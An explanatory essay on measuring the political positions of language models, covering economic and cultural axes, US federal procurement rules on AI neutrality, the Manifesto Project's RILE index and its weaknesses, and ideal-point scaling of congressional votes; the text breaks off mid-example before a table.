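# Placing language models in political space: manifesto coding, ideal-point scaling and the number of dimensions

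## Political dimensions and what it means to place a language model on them

Political scientists often describe politics as a space in which each party, legislator or voter is a point, and those who tend to take the same side are close together. Since 2023 researchers have placed large language models (LLMs), the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, in the same kind of space. They give the models survey questions to answer, bills to vote on or politicians to describe, and score the results. Models usually come out moderate to slightly left of centre, according to Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*. That description assumes a single line from left to right, which may not be enough.

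### Points, issues and axes

To see the spatial idea on one issue, suppose public spending is measured from 0 (very low) to 10 (very high), current spending is at 7, and a bill would cut it to 4. A legislator who prefers a level of 3 would vote for the bill, because 4 is closer to 3 than 7 is, while one who prefers 8 would vote against it. An observer who sees only the votes can infer that the two legislators are on opposite sides of 5.5, the midpoint between the bill and the status quo. With hundreds of votes, the observer can rank the whole chamber. Political scientists call each legislator's estimated location an ideal point.

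Politics covers hundreds of issues, but people's opinions on them are correlated. People who want higher taxes on the rich also tend to want stronger unions, so a researcher who knows their opinion on one issue can guess their opinion on the other better than chance. A political dimension, or axis, summarizes a set of correlated opinions. Political scientists call it latent because they can't observe it directly and have to infer it from patterns in answers, votes or text. The most familiar dimension is left-right, though its content varies across countries and decades.

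What a researcher can infer depends on the instrument, meaning the set of questions, bills or texts together with its scoring rule. A questionnaire about taxes cannot measure disagreement about abortion. Some instruments also fix the axis in advance. In the Manifesto Project's left-right index (RILE), for example, certain categories of statement are counted as "left" and others as "right".

Many political scientists divide left-right into an economic axis and a cultural axis. The economic axis runs from redistribution, regulation and public ownership to low taxes and free markets. The cultural axis covers abortion, same-sex marriage, immigration, national identity and respect for authority. Scholars of European parties call a version of it GAL-TAN, from Green, Alternative, Libertarian at one end to Traditional, Authoritarian, Nationalist at the other. The Chapel Hill Expert Survey (CHES)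 asks political scientists to score European parties separately on general left-right, economic left-right and GAL-TAN. Separate scores show, for example, that a party that defends generous pensions and wants to stop immigration is on the left economically and near the TAN end culturally. A single average would place it beside centrist parties with which it agrees about very little.

The split appears in the United States as well as Europe. In *Only a Little to the Left*, Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025) cite research finding that two left-right scales, one economic and one cultural, describe US public opinion better than a single scale, and they score language models on both.

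### How a model comes to give a political answer

Developers first train a language model on a very large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Further training on sample answers and on ratings of the model's own answers turns it into an instruction-tuned model, which responds to requests and declines some of them. Both kinds of model compute a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A political answer is therefore a draw from a distribution, and a second draw can differ. Researchers can remove most of this randomness by setting the "temperature" to zero, which makes the software always pick the most likely token. Aldahoul and colleagues did this with 43 models and got nearly identical answers when they repeated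 a prompt. This stability is modest, since they also stress that answers depend heavily on how the prompt is worded and what role it assigns.

How researchers question the model matters a good deal. In a forced-choice prompt, the researcher allows only listed answers and often assigns a role as well. Aldahoul and colleagues told each model to pretend to be a member of the US House of Representatives and to pick "Yay", "Nay" or "Abstain". Such answers match the format of real votes, but Faulborn and colleagues object that they resemble nothing ordinary users ask for. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) makes the same complaint about multiple-choice tests. Free text is closer to ordinary use, but researchers then have to interpret it. Faulborn and colleagues trained a classifier to label each answer as agreeing, disagreeing, neutral or unrelated, and they discarded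 about a third of their data because the classifier was not confident enough.

Refusals complicate scoring in either format. Suppose a model gives the left answer to four questions out of ten and declines the other six. Its answers are 100% left if the researcher drops the refusals, but 40% left if the researcher counts them as neutral. Neither choice is wrong, but two studies that choose differently can report different positions for the same model.

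Aldahoul and colleagues define a model's political "position" behaviourally, as a fairly stable pattern in its answers that researchers can locate in a space built for human actors. They make no claim about what the model believes. Political scientists treat legislators in much the same way, estimating an ideal point from recorded votes without trying to determine what the legislators believe. But a legislator has one voting record, while a model has a separate record for each role and wording it is given, so Aldahoul and colleagues call their estimates "role-conditioned". A position belongs to a model version under a given instrument and prompt, and a number without those details is hard to interpret.

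### Three meanings of "one-dimensional"

The claim that language models' politics are one-dimensional can mean that a single dimension describes the human political space in which the models are placed, the differences between models, or the answers of one model. Each of these claims needs its own evidence, because none of them implies either of the others.

Researchers estimate a human reference space from people or parties before they project any language model into it, and that space may need more than one axis. Community Notes, the fact-checking system of the social network X, is an example from outside the study of language models. Users write notes on misleading posts, and other users rate them. X publishes a note only if raters who usually disagree both find it helpful, and its software identifies such raters by placing everyone on one line. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault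 Lines*, refitted the underlying model to 212.9 million ratings with two axes. One axis was left-right politics. The other was largely independent of it, and they interpreted it as trust in institutions, so a second axis need not be the cultural one. The one-axis fit makes a note that splits people over institutions look only weakly divisive and rather unhelpful, and it hides the support the note had at one end of the missing axis.

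Researchers can count too many dimensions or too few. An extra axis always absorbs some variation, even if only noise, so Andreou and Sirivianos tested whether it improved predictions of ratings that the model had not seen. The second axis did, and a third added little. They also cite earlier work on legislatures showing that when parties are strongly polarised, votes follow the party line and one axis fits well, even if the legislators disagree among themselves in several ways. A one-dimensional result can therefore reflect the voting environment more than the legislators' preferences.

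How many axes describe the differences between models? The answer can be one even where the human space plainly has two. Take three invented models on scales from −10 (left) to +10 (right):

| Model | Economic score | Cultural score |
|---|---|---|
| A | −6 | −9 |
| B | −4 | −6 |
| C | −2 | −3 |

The three points lie on a straight line, so one number is enough to tell the models apart. Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which scores vary most, would assign all of the variation to a single component. If a fourth model scored −6 and −2, with the same economic score as A but much milder cultural answers, one number would no longer be enough.

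The line through A, B and C also may not represent ideology, because the same scores would arise if all three models leaned the same way and differed only in how often they chose the neutral option. Any three models, plotted as points, can span at most two dimensions. If the reference space has only one axis, models projected into it can differ only along that axis, so such a study is not evidence that one axis is enough.

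Comparing one model's answers across issues and prompts shows whether its economic and cultural answers go together. A model that favours higher taxes and stricter immigration rules would average close to the centre without giving any centrist answers. Aldahoul and colleagues report this sort of offsetting across topics in the United States, where the same model can give more liberal answers than strong Democrats on one issue and more conservative answers than strong Republicans on another.

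A researcher can also put the same questions to a model in twenty wordings, or under twenty assigned roles, and check whether the prompts that push its economic answers leftward push its cultural answers leftward too. If they do, the two sets of answers behave like one dimension for that model. A single wording is not enough for this test, because it gives only one economic score and one cultural score, and a correlation needs several pairs. Faulborn and colleagues tested a more basic condition, that the model has a position at all, by reversing each of their statements. They reasoned that a model that agrees with both a statement and its political opposite has no position.

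### Why positions are measured

Much of the interest in placing models politically comes from a worry that, if many people take political information from chatbots, slanted answers might move opinion. Aldahoul and colleagues tested this in a randomised experiment. Voters who discussed a policy issue with a model moved towards its measured position by 3.5 percentage points on average, but the movement came from conversations in which the researchers had told the model to argue for one side. Without that instruction they detected no effect, and their estimate was precise enough to exclude the smallest shift they had decided beforehand to count as meaningful. The evidence therefore supports concern about deliberate steering more than concern about default positions. Slant also matters to researchers who use models to simulate survey respondents and code political texts, because it could bias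 their results.

In the United States, there is now a legal reason to assess the political leanings of language models. President Trump's executive order of 23 July 2025, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", set two principles for the models that federal agencies buy, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. That December, the director of the White House budget office turned these principles into purchasing rules in a memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought 2025). Models must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools", and developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to add the principles to their procurement policies. The memo expires two years after its date unless the budget office decides otherwise. It doesn't specify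 a political scale or a score that models must reach. Agencies must collect documentation and may also ask for the vendor's own bias tests, such as pairs of prompts on political topics. Hickok (2026) objected in March that this lets vendors evaluate themselves.

The rules were still changing in the autumn of 2026. The Department of Energy (2026) had sent the principles to its purchasing staff in May. Under a Pentagon memo of 20 October, compliance is mandatory, and the memo includes template contract language (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, instead adopted a new clause that drops the ban on "partisan or ideological judgments" and asks contractors for "reasonable efforts" towards factual and objective answers (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*).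 The government keeps the right to run automated tests for bias and for "unsolicited ideological content". The clause took effect on 19 October, with formal rulemaking still to follow (Wiley Rein, 2026, *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*). Outside procurement, the FTC, the federal consumer-protection regulator, took comments until 31 July on a proposed statement that AI companies may be deceiving consumers if they distort outputs for undisclosed ideological ends.

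The laboratories' own tests mostly do not measure a model's political location. OpenAI wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics, with the five on each topic ranging from charged liberal to charged conservative phrasing. Another model graded the answers for five faults, including voicing personal political opinions, covering only one side and refusing without good reason. OpenAI calls these faults "axes", though none is a direction in political space. The score runs from 0 to 1 and has no sign, so the older GPT-4o's worst-case score of 0.107 does not show whether its answers leaned left or right.

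Anthropic, the maker of Claude, aims for a model that can describe each side's views in terms that side would recognise and support. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) reports that the company's test uses paired prompts from opposing standpoints and measures how well the model engages with each and how often it refuses. Anthropic conceded at the time that there is no agreed definition or measure of political bias. It now also includes a section on political bias and even-handedness in a system card, the safety document it publishes with a model.

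A test of even-handedness compares how a model treats two users, while a measure of its political position compares its answers with those of other actors. A model could write equally strong essays for and against a wealth tax, whoever asks, and still favour taxing wealth whenever a questionnaire forces it to take a side. It would pass the test of even-handedness and be placed on the economic left. Another model might choose the middle option on every item but fail the test by refusing to write one of the two essays.

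## The Manifesto Project: turning coded sentences into a left-right score

The most common way to place a party from its own words is to have people label each statement in its election manifesto. The Manifesto Project has the largest collection of these labels, and its left-right index, RILE, reduces a manifesto to one number. Researchers have adapted the project's categories to texts written by language models, and the index's weaknesses matter for those texts too.

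David Robertson drew up the first version of the categories in 1976 to study party competition in Britain. An international research group founded in 1979 extended them to other countries, and the WZB, a social science institute in Berlin, funded the work from 1989, according to the project's coding handbook, *Manifesto Coding Instructions* (Volkens 2002). *Scaling Policy Preferences from Coded Political Texts* (Lowe, Benoit and colleagues 2011) reports that the project had coded more than 3,000 manifestos from over 650 parties by 2011. Manifestos suit the purpose because they cover many subjects and appear before every election. Party conventions usually ratify them, so they represent the whole party rather than one faction. If a party publishes no manifesto, coders use a substitute, such as a newspaper summary of its pledges.

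### From text to percentages

A coder first splits the manifesto into quasi-sentences, each of which contains exactly one political statement and never extends past a full stop. "We will cut taxes and reduce our military forces" is one sentence but two quasi-sentences, because it makes two pledges. A long sentence that makes a single point stays whole. Coders skip headings, tables and the party leader's introduction.

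The coder then assigns each quasi-sentence to one of 56 categories, grouped into seven domains: external relations, freedom and democracy, the political system, the economy, welfare and quality of life, the fabric of society, and social groups. In the Manifesto Research Group's *Standard Coding Categories Used to Code Party Election Programmes* (2025), "Free Enterprise" covers praise for capitalism, private property and individual initiative, while "Traditional Morality: Positive" covers religion, the stability of the family and the suppression of "unseemly behaviour". A statement that fits no category gets the code 000, but Volkens tells coders to avoid this if they can. A linking sentence with no content of its own takes the category of the argument around it, so in a passage about payments to farmers, "To this end, we envisage several measures" counts as a statement on agriculture.

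The handbook includes a short practice passage on foreign policy, which the coder splits into seven quasi-sentences:

| Statement, in brief | Category |
|---|---|
| New initiatives in international policy | 107 Internationalism: positive |
| Promote peace | 106 Peace |
| Ban chemical weapons | 105 Military: negative |
| Keep out cruise missiles | 105 Military: negative |
| Start talks on removing nuclear bases | 105 Military: negative |
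| Give more aid to developing countries | 107 Internationalism: positive |
| Protect the status of refugees | 201 Freedom and human rights |

The three disarmament pledges count separately because each names a different measure. A general promise to disarm would count as only one quasi-sentence, so the subjects a manifesto covers in detail count for more.

Finally, the project divides the number of quasi-sentences in each category by the total, which includes those that coders could not classify. "Military: negative" makes up three sevenths of the practice passage, or 43%. Real manifestos are far longer. The digitally coded programmes described in *The Manifesto Corpus* (Merz, Regel and Lewandowski 2016) average about 900 quasi-sentences.

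### Why emphasis might reveal a position

The percentage of a manifesto that falls in a category measures attention, so a theory is needed to connect it to a position. The project's founders relied on saliency theory, which holds that parties compete by stressing different subjects and seldom contradict one another. No party campaigns for more crime or against peace. On this view, a law-and-order party differs from others in how much of its manifesto it devotes to the police. Similarly, Hanretty (2024) explains in *How left- or right-wing are parties' 2024 manifestos?* that a party that cares about equality writes about the regulation or nationalisation it wants and does not argue at length about why markets fail.

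Saliency theory explains why many of the categories have only one side. There is a category for peace but none for war, and the one for environmental protection has no direct opposite. But the scheme also has opposed pairs for the military, trade protection, European integration, traditional morality and several other subjects, and these would be pointless if parties never disagreed. Lowe and colleagues conclude that the project's own data refute the claim that all parties take the same side. Parties differ even on the environment. Lowe and colleagues quote a 1988 manifesto in which the Danish Liberals insisted that environmental policy must not leave Danish companies worse off than foreign competitors.

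They also object that saliency theory merges a party's position on a subject with the importance it gives the subject. A liberal party and a far-right party may both think social values matter a great deal but want opposite things.

### RILE and the logit alternative

RILE uses 26 of the 56 categories, 13 on each side. If R is the number of quasi-sentences in the right categories, L the number in the left categories and N the total, then

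RILE = 100 × (R − L) / N

The score could run from −100 to +100, but nearly all manifestos fall between −50 and +50. These are the categories:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Economic | Nationalisation (413); direct government control of the economy (412); economic planning (404); market regulation (403); tariffs and other protection for home industry (406); a larger welfare state (504); more education (506); support for workers and trade unions (701) | Free enterprise (401); incentives for business (402); free trade (407); economic orthodoxy, such as cutting deficits (414); a smaller welfare state (505) |
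| Social and foreign policy | Peace (106); disarmament and lower military spending (105); anti-imperialism (103); international cooperation (107); democracy (202) | A stronger military (104); patriotism and nationalism (601); traditional morality (603); law and order (605); political authority (305); support for the constitution (203); freedom and human rights (201); social harmony (606) |

The rows correspond to two scales separate from RILE, one for state involvement in the economy and one for social liberalism against conservatism. Kenneth Benoit and Michael Laver built these scales from the same categories in 2007.

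Some of the assignments look odd for actual sentences. RILE counts freedom and human rights as right-wing, so in the practice passage above the promise to protect refugees offsets one of the six left statements, and the passage scores about −71 instead of −86 or −100. *Additive manifesto decomposition* (Ceron, Nikolaev and Padó, 2023) includes among its German examples a 2021 pledge by the Greens to ensure that storage and shipments are strictly monitored. The project's coder put it under law and order, which RILE counts as right-wing.

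Suppose a party's manifesto has 100 quasi-sentences, of which 20 are right, 30 are left and 50 are neither. Its RILE score is 20 − 30 = −10. If the party adds another 100 quasi-sentences on culture and farming, which are outside RILE, the score moves towards the centre, to −5, although the left and right statements are unchanged. Those who accept saliency theory can accept this shift, because the party now gives left-right matters a smaller share of its attention. Those who think a party's position is separate from the attention it pays to an issue would consider the shift an error. Uncodable text, which makes up 6.8% of the average manifesto, dilutes the score in the same way.

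Lowe and colleagues propose a logit scale, which compares the two sides only with each other:

logit RILE = ln((R + 0.5) / (L + 0.5))

The example gives ln(20.5 / 30.5), or about −0.40, both before and after the additions. The 0.5 keeps the formula defined when one side has no statements and makes scores based on very few statements more stable.

The logarithm makes each further statement count for less as the total grows. If a manifesto has 50 statements for European integration and 20 against, a reader would hardly see one more statement against integration as a change of policy. If the counts were 10 and 4, the extra statement would be noticeable. On the logit scale, it moves the score by about 0.05 in the first case and 0.20 in the second. The subtraction in RILE would give it the same weight in both cases if the texts were the same length.

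The logit scale also has a weakness on narrow topics. If a manifesto of 1,000 sentences has one sentence for free trade and none against it, its logit score on trade is ln(1.5 / 0.5), or 1.10, the same as for a manifesto with hundreds of sentences on free trade, split about three to one in favor. Lowe and colleagues therefore report the importance of each topic separately, along with a margin of error. They approximate the variance of a logit score as 1/(R + 0.5) + 1/(L + 0.5). For the text with 20 right and 30 left statements, this gives a 95% interval from about −0.96 to 0.16, which includes an even balance. A manifesto of 900 quasi-sentences in the same proportions has an interval from about −0.59 to −0.22. A hundred statements are too few to establish that this text leans left, and the same problem can arise with a chatbot's answer.

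### Two texts with the same score

Neither formula separates economic from cultural content. For example, two texts of 100 quasi-sentences each could differ widely in content and still get the same score. Text A has 20 statements praising free enterprise, which RILE counts as right, and 20 about peace, which it counts as left. Text B has 20 calling for a larger welfare state, counted as left, and 20 defending traditional morality, counted as right. The other 60 in each text are in categories that RILE leaves out.

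| | Economic (right − left) | Social (right − left) | RILE | Logit RILE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text A | +20 | −20 | 0 | 0 |
| Text B | −20 | +20 | 0 | 0 |

A pacifist free-marketeer and a religious supporter of the welfare state get the same left-right score and both look like centrists, but they are at opposite corners on Benoit and Laver's two scales.

The economic and social scales together use all 26 RILE categories and share none, so if each is calculated as a percentage difference, RILE is their sum. Any two manifestos whose economic and social scores add up to the same total therefore get the same RILE score, even if they differ on both scales. RILE also gives one economic statement the same weight as one social statement, which is a choice rather than an empirical finding.

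Benoit and Laver's social scale does not quite match GAL-TAN because it falls short at the left end. RILE counts support for traditional morality as right-wing but leaves out the opposite category, which covers support for divorce and abortion. It also counts appeals to patriotism as right-wing but omits opposition to nationalism. A manifesto could contain 20 sentences defending abortion rights and gain no left points for them. Only sentences about peace, disarmament, anti-imperialism, international cooperation or democracy count as socially left. A culturally liberal text that contains little about foreign policy may therefore look more centrist than it is.

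### The British manifestos of 2024

Hanretty scored the manifestos for the UK general election of July 2024 about two weeks after their release. Hand coding takes too long for that, so he used a language model that the Manifesto Project had fine-tuned (trained further) on its own coded sentences. A software package split the manifestos into whole sentences, and the model labelled those rather than quasi-sentences.

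On RILE, Reform UK was to the right of the Conservatives, who were to the right of Labour. The Greens, the Scottish National Party and Plaid Cymru were to the left of both Labour and the Liberal Democrats. Hanretty found the order mostly sensible but had doubts about the relative positions of Labour and the Liberal Democrats.

The shares behind the scores are less tidy. Labour and the Conservatives both wrote most about expanding the welfare state, at about 12% of sentences each, and seven categories appear in both parties' top ten. Labour's second and third categories were law and order (9.3%) and political authority (6.8%), which RILE counts as right-wing. Hanretty published the ten largest categories for three parties, and their shares can be sorted into Benoit and Laver's two scales:

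| Top ten categories only, % of sentences | Economic (right − left) | Social (right − left) | Outside RILE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | −23.5 | +16.1 | 18.5 |
| Conservatives | −15.6 | +11.1 | 21.7 |
| Greens | −23.4 | +4.2 | 39.5 |

These partial sums cover between 56% and 67% of each manifesto, and the smaller categories could change them. Still, Labour and the Greens are level on the economic scale, so the whole gap between them comes from the social scale. Labour is to the left of the Conservatives economically and to their right socially, so the two differences partly cancel when RILE adds them.

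The apparent reversal on the social axis, however, depends on one category, political authority, whose ideological content is doubtful. It includes claims that one's own party is fit to govern and its rivals are not. The classifier put "I have changed my party" there, along with a voter's account of switching to Labour. These are campaign lines from an opposition party expecting to win. Without that category, Labour's social score would be 9.3, a little below the Conservatives' 11.1.

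A change of coder between two elections can also look like a change of policy. Compared with their hand-coded scores for 2019, five of the six parties plotted had barely moved, and Labour had shifted a long way to the right. Hanretty then ran the classifier on the 2019 Labour and Conservative manifestos. It placed Labour among the other left-wing parties, whereas the human coder had placed it well to their left, and it placed the Conservatives further left than the human coder had. When the classifier scored both years, both parties had moved right, Labour by a lot and the Conservatives slightly. Despite these problems, Hanretty was more comfortable defending the classifier's decisions than defending RILE itself.

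### How reliable are the human coders?

Nearly every manifesto in the collection was coded only once, by one person, so the published data cannot show how often a second coder would have disagreed. In *Coder Reliability and Misclassification in the Human Coding of Party Manifestos*, Mikhaylov, Laver and Benoit (2011) asked trained coders to label sample manifestos from the project, then compared the results with one another and with the project's official answers. They used these comparisons to estimate how often coders confuse each category with each of the others, and how this affects RILE. They judged the misclassification "serious and systemic" and recommended a much simpler scheme.

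Counting how often two coders agree overstates their reliability, because they would sometimes agree by luck. Researchers usually correct for this with kappa, which is 1 when coders agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more often than chance would produce. Benoit's course slides *Day 3* (2011) include an example in which two coders mark ten items as yes or no and agree on six. Given how often each coder says yes, they would be expected to agree on 5.6 of the ten by chance. Kappa is then (0.60 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56), or about 0.09.

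The project's own published reliability figure is instead the correlation between a coder's category percentages on a training text and the percentages in a master coding. Two coders who each find ten statements about peace and ten about farming would match perfectly on this measure, even if they picked entirely different sentences.

Defenders of the data can reply that RILE depends only on how many sentences are coded left, right or neither. A coder who confuses peace with opposition to the military leaves the score unchanged, since both categories are on the left. Only mistakes that move a sentence from one of these three groups to another affect the score, and some of those cancel out. Merz and colleagues, who work on the project, add that coders are native speakers of the manifesto's language and get extensive feedback during training. Since 2009 the project has also stored each code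 with its sentence, so outsiders can check the decisions. Before that, most coders handed in only the totals for each category.

But coding errors can change the score even when they are equally common in both directions. Suppose a coder puts one in ten right statements on the left and one in ten left statements on the right. The text with 20 right and 30 left statements appears to have 21 and 29, and its RILE score shrinks from −10 to −8. Random errors of this kind make every party look more moderate. They have little effect on the order of parties, which may be why Benoit and Laver found a high correlation between RILE and experts' left-right placements in 2007. They distort comparisons between elections more, because a real shift may be only a few points.

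### A fixed list of categories

RILE applies the same 26 categories to every country and every election since 1945. *The Left-Right Ideology*, an MZES project at the University of Mannheim, objects that party competition keeps changing what left and right mean. For example, RILE counts support for tariffs as left and support for free trade as right, so a nationalist party moves left when it promises to protect domestic industry. The index also produces some implausible histories. It suggests that parties leapfrog one another on the left-right scale over time, according to the replication data for *Assessing the validity of the manifesto common space scores* (Flentje, König and Marbach 2017).

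The argument for a fixed list is that it makes comparison easier. If "left" were defined differently in 1960 and 2020, a party's score could change even if its programme did not. Volkens presents the general, unchanging categories as the means of comparing parties across countries and decades. This is a reasonable defence of the coding scheme but a weaker one of the index, because researchers can keep the codes and combine them differently. The Manifesto Project's own software computes RILE, its logit version and several other scales from the same percentages, and lets users write new ones.

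RILE's omissions are as contentious as its inclusions. It leaves out environmental protection, both multiculturalism categories, both European integration categories and social justice. In the 2024 Green manifesto, environmental protection, opposition to growth and equality made up a third of all sentences, but these sentences only pulled the score toward zero. The omissions may have mattered little for much of the scheme's history, but immigration, climate and Europe are now central to the cultural axis on which many parties compete.

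Saliency theorists might answer that the environment has no place in a left-right index if every party favours protecting it. Lowe and colleagues tested an alternative, a logit score with statements for environmental protection and against growth on one side and statements for higher productivity on the other. It roughly tracked where experts placed parties on the trade-off between the environment and growth. The simple percentage of environmental statements did not do badly either, but it could not distinguish a party hostile to environmental policy from one that had not mentioned it.

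Parties' positions on immigration are harder to recover because the standard scheme has no category for it. Coders put statements about it under multiculturalism, minority groups, human rights or national way of life. A comparison of methods published on the London School of Economics blog EUROPP (2017) found that expert placements and two kinds of manual coding designed for immigration broadly agreed on parties' positions, while the Manifesto Project's measure gave poor or inconsistent results.

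### One axis or two?

RILE assumes a single axis, so it cannot show that one is enough. In 2000 Matthew Gabel and John Huber proposed deriving the axis's content from the data instead of from a researcher's list of left and right categories. They ran a factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying dimensions behind the correlations among many variables, on all the coded categories and took the first factor as left-right. Because this method, which they called "vanilla", stops after the first factor, it still yields a single axis, however many factors the data would support.

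Däubler and Benoit (2022), in *Scaling hand-coded political texts to learn more about left-right policy content*, also try to assume as little as possible about what left-right contains. They treat it as a "super-dimension" and estimate how closely particular policy dimensions are associated with it. The economy and culture can then be separate dimensions that both contribute to a broader one, so finding a general left-right axis does not rule out a separate cultural axis. Trastulli, in *Two is better than one?*, criticises most indexes built on manifesto data, including RILE, for taking left-right to be one-dimensional. He uses Western European parties from 1999 to 2019 to test an index derived from a prior definition.

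Manifesto percentages are also difficult to factor-analyse because they must add up to 100. A party that writes more about the environment has to write less about something else, and this alone creates correlations between categories. A factor may therefore separate parties that talk about different things without separating parties that disagree. These are the same only if saliency theory is right, so someone who rejects the theory has reason to distrust both one-factor and two-factor results from such data. Ceron and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing what German parties write within each policy domain and then averaging across domains with equal weights, so a party's favourite subjects do not dominate its position.

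Expert surveys do not settle the matter either. RILE correlates highly with expert scores when experts are asked for a single left-right number, but that comparison cannot reveal a missing dimension. *Machine Learning and Statistical Approaches to Measuring Similarity of Political Parties* (Boratyn, Brzyski and colleagues, 2023) also notes that researchers tend to find that expert surveys agree closely with other sources except manifestos, although this may be due to poor scaling rather than the coded texts.

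Lowe and colleagues provided the best evidence that the data can support a second axis with a narrower test. They computed a logit score from only the two traditional morality categories, for and against, and compared it with experts' placements of parties on social liberalism. The relationship was nearly linear. Benoit and Laver had treated social liberalism and economics as the two basic axes of competition in every country they surveyed. The coded manifestos therefore contain information about cultural position, including the opposition to traditional morality that RILE discards. Lowe and colleagues took no view on how many dimensions party politics has, but their result makes it possible to score a text separately on culture and economics. Adding the two scores together loses little information only if they move together across the texts being compared, so a researcher still has to check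 whether they do.

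## Votes in the US Congress: estimating ideal points and counting dimensions

To scale votes, researchers start with a table of legislators' yes and no votes and look for the arrangement of legislators and bills that best accounts for it. Unlike RILE, this requires no list of left and right categories. Political scientists developed the main methods on roll-call votes in the US Congress, which record each member's choice and go back to 1789. The same mathematics works for a language model that votes on bills or answers yes-or-no questions, because its answers can be added to the table as another row.

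### From a preferred policy to a probability

In the earlier spending example, a legislator who prefers a level of 3 votes to cut spending from 7 to 4, because 4 is closer. Real legislators sometimes vote for the option that is further away, so the model needs an element of chance. Clinton, Jackman and Rivers (2004), in *The Statistical Analysis of Roll Call Data*, give each option a utility equal to minus the squared distance from the legislator's ideal point, plus a random error. The legislator picks the option with the higher utility. Let x be the ideal point, y the policy if the bill passes, n the policy if it fails and σ the size of the random part. When the squares are multiplied out, x² cancels, which leaves

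Pr(yes) = F(b·x − a), where b = 2(y − n)/σ and a = (y² − n²)/σ

F is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability and equals 0.5 at zero. Clinton and colleagues use the normal distribution for F. Seo, Lee and colleagues (2026) assume a different distribution for the errors in *Uncertainty-Aware Ideal Point Estimation via Variational EM with Pólya-Gamma Identity*, which gives the same expression with a logistic curve.

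For the spending bill, y is 4 and n is 7. If σ is 10, then b is −0.6 and a is −3.3. With the normal curve, a legislator at 3 has a 93% probability of voting yes, one at 5 has a 62% probability and one at 8 has a 7% probability. The probability is exactly 50% at a/b, or 5.5, the midpoint between the two policies.

The equation is also the two-parameter model of item response theory (IRT), which comes from educational testing. There, x is a student's ability, b is a question's discrimination and a is its difficulty. A question with a large b separates strong students from weak ones sharply, while one with b near zero barely separates them. Raising a makes a correct answer less likely for everyone. In a legislature, x is a member's position on the axis. Political scientists mostly want to estimate these positions, whereas testers are mostly interested in the questions. The size of b shows how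 sharply a vote divides members along the axis, and its sign shows which end supports the bill. Raising a makes every member less likely to support the bill.

With two axes, b·x becomes b₁x₁ + b₂x₂. A tax bill might have a large b₁ and a b₂ near zero, while an abortion bill might have the reverse. Legislators who are equally likely to vote either way lie on a line called the cutting line, and its angle shows which axis the vote divided legislators along.

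Researchers observe only the votes, so they have to estimate x, b and a together. If they knew either the legislators' positions or the bills' parameters, they could find the other by regression. Clinton and colleagues alternate between these two steps thousands of times, drawing a plausible value for each unknown every time. The spread of the draws measures the uncertainty. In the Senate of 1999–2000, Susan Collins had a 98% chance of being the 50th senator counting from the left. There were 22 candidates for the 33rd senator, whose vote can decide whether a liberal president's veto survives, although the location of that position was quite certain.

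### How W-NOMINATE differs

Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal developed W-NOMINATE, the best-known scaling procedure. It uses the same spatial idea, but its utility curve is a bell curve, which flattens out far from the legislator's position. Under the squared-distance rule, a legislator's preference between two options gets stronger the further the legislator is from both. A socialist choosing between two very conservative budgets would strongly favour the less conservative one under the squared-distance rule, but would be close to indifferent under W-NOMINATE.

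*Scaling Roll Call Votes with wnominate in R* (Poole, Lewis and colleagues, 2011) describes software that estimates parameters for the bills, then for the legislators, then the weight of each axis and the amount of noise, and repeats the cycle until the estimates barely change. The software keeps every legislator inside a circle of radius 1 and by default drops votes in which fewer than 2.5% of members were on the losing side. Unlike Bayesian methods, it doesn't start from prior distributions. Clinton and Jackman (2009) consider this difference important because classical inference assumes repeated random samples, and a legislature's voting record is not a random sample.

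The choice of method makes little difference for an ordinary Congress. When Clinton and colleagues applied both methods to the House of 1999–2000, the two sets of positions correlated at 0.996. Their own method used 1,073 roll calls and the other used 871, because theirs kept more of the lopsided votes. The additional votes helped it distinguish among the most left-wing Democrats.

When the data are unusual, they matter more than the choice of method. Poole and colleagues list three kinds of table that W-NOMINATE handles badly or not at all: those that are too small; those with no voting errors, because the procedure needs some errors to work out how far apart the legislators are; and those in which separate groups of legislators have no members in common. Studies of language models can run into any of these problems. A researcher who puts 30 new questions to ten models has a small table,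 and if no politician has answered the same questions, nothing links the models to politicians.

### Direction, scale and rotation

Votes alone don't determine the numbers on the axis. If every x is doubled and every b halved, b·x stays the same and so do all the predicted votes. Flipping the signs of both also leaves the predictions unchanged, so the data don't determine whether conservatives are on the right or the left. Researchers therefore have to add constraints. Clinton and colleagues suggest placing Edward Kennedy, a liberal senator, at −1 and Jesse Helms, a conservative, at +1. Another option is to give the positions a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, which sets the scale but not the direction. In W-NOMINATE, the user names one legislator for each axis who should have a positive score.

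Two axes need more anchors than one, because the whole map can also be rotated or stretched. A space with d dimensions requires d(d + 1) restrictions, or six for a plane, which researchers can impose by fixing the positions of three legislators. Researchers choose names for the axes, such as "economic" or "cultural", after looking at which members and bills are at the ends.

Comparisons over time have the same problem. If every senator seems to have moved left between two periods, the bills could equally have changed instead. Clinton and colleagues ran into this problem when they studied Jim Jeffords, who left the Republicans in May 2001, giving Democrats control of the Senate. They could estimate only how far senators had moved relative to one another. Two versions of a language model that vote on different sets of bills are just as hard to compare, unless the two sets of votes have some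 bills or voters in common.

### What principal component analysis does

PCA does not assume a theory of how legislators vote. It finds the direction along which the rows of a table vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures most of the remaining variation, and so on. For roll calls, Clinton and colleagues subtract each legislator's average and each vote's average from the table, correlate every legislator with every other, and use the leading components of those correlations as ideal points. This is fast, and factor analysis, a closely related method, supplies starting values for the slower methods. But PCA treats votes as a linear function of position, and in the 1999–2000 House it distinguished less well among members at the extremes.

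With questionnaires, researchers more often correlate the questions. Suppose eight actors answer three economic and three cultural items, and each answer is coded +1 for right or −1 for left:

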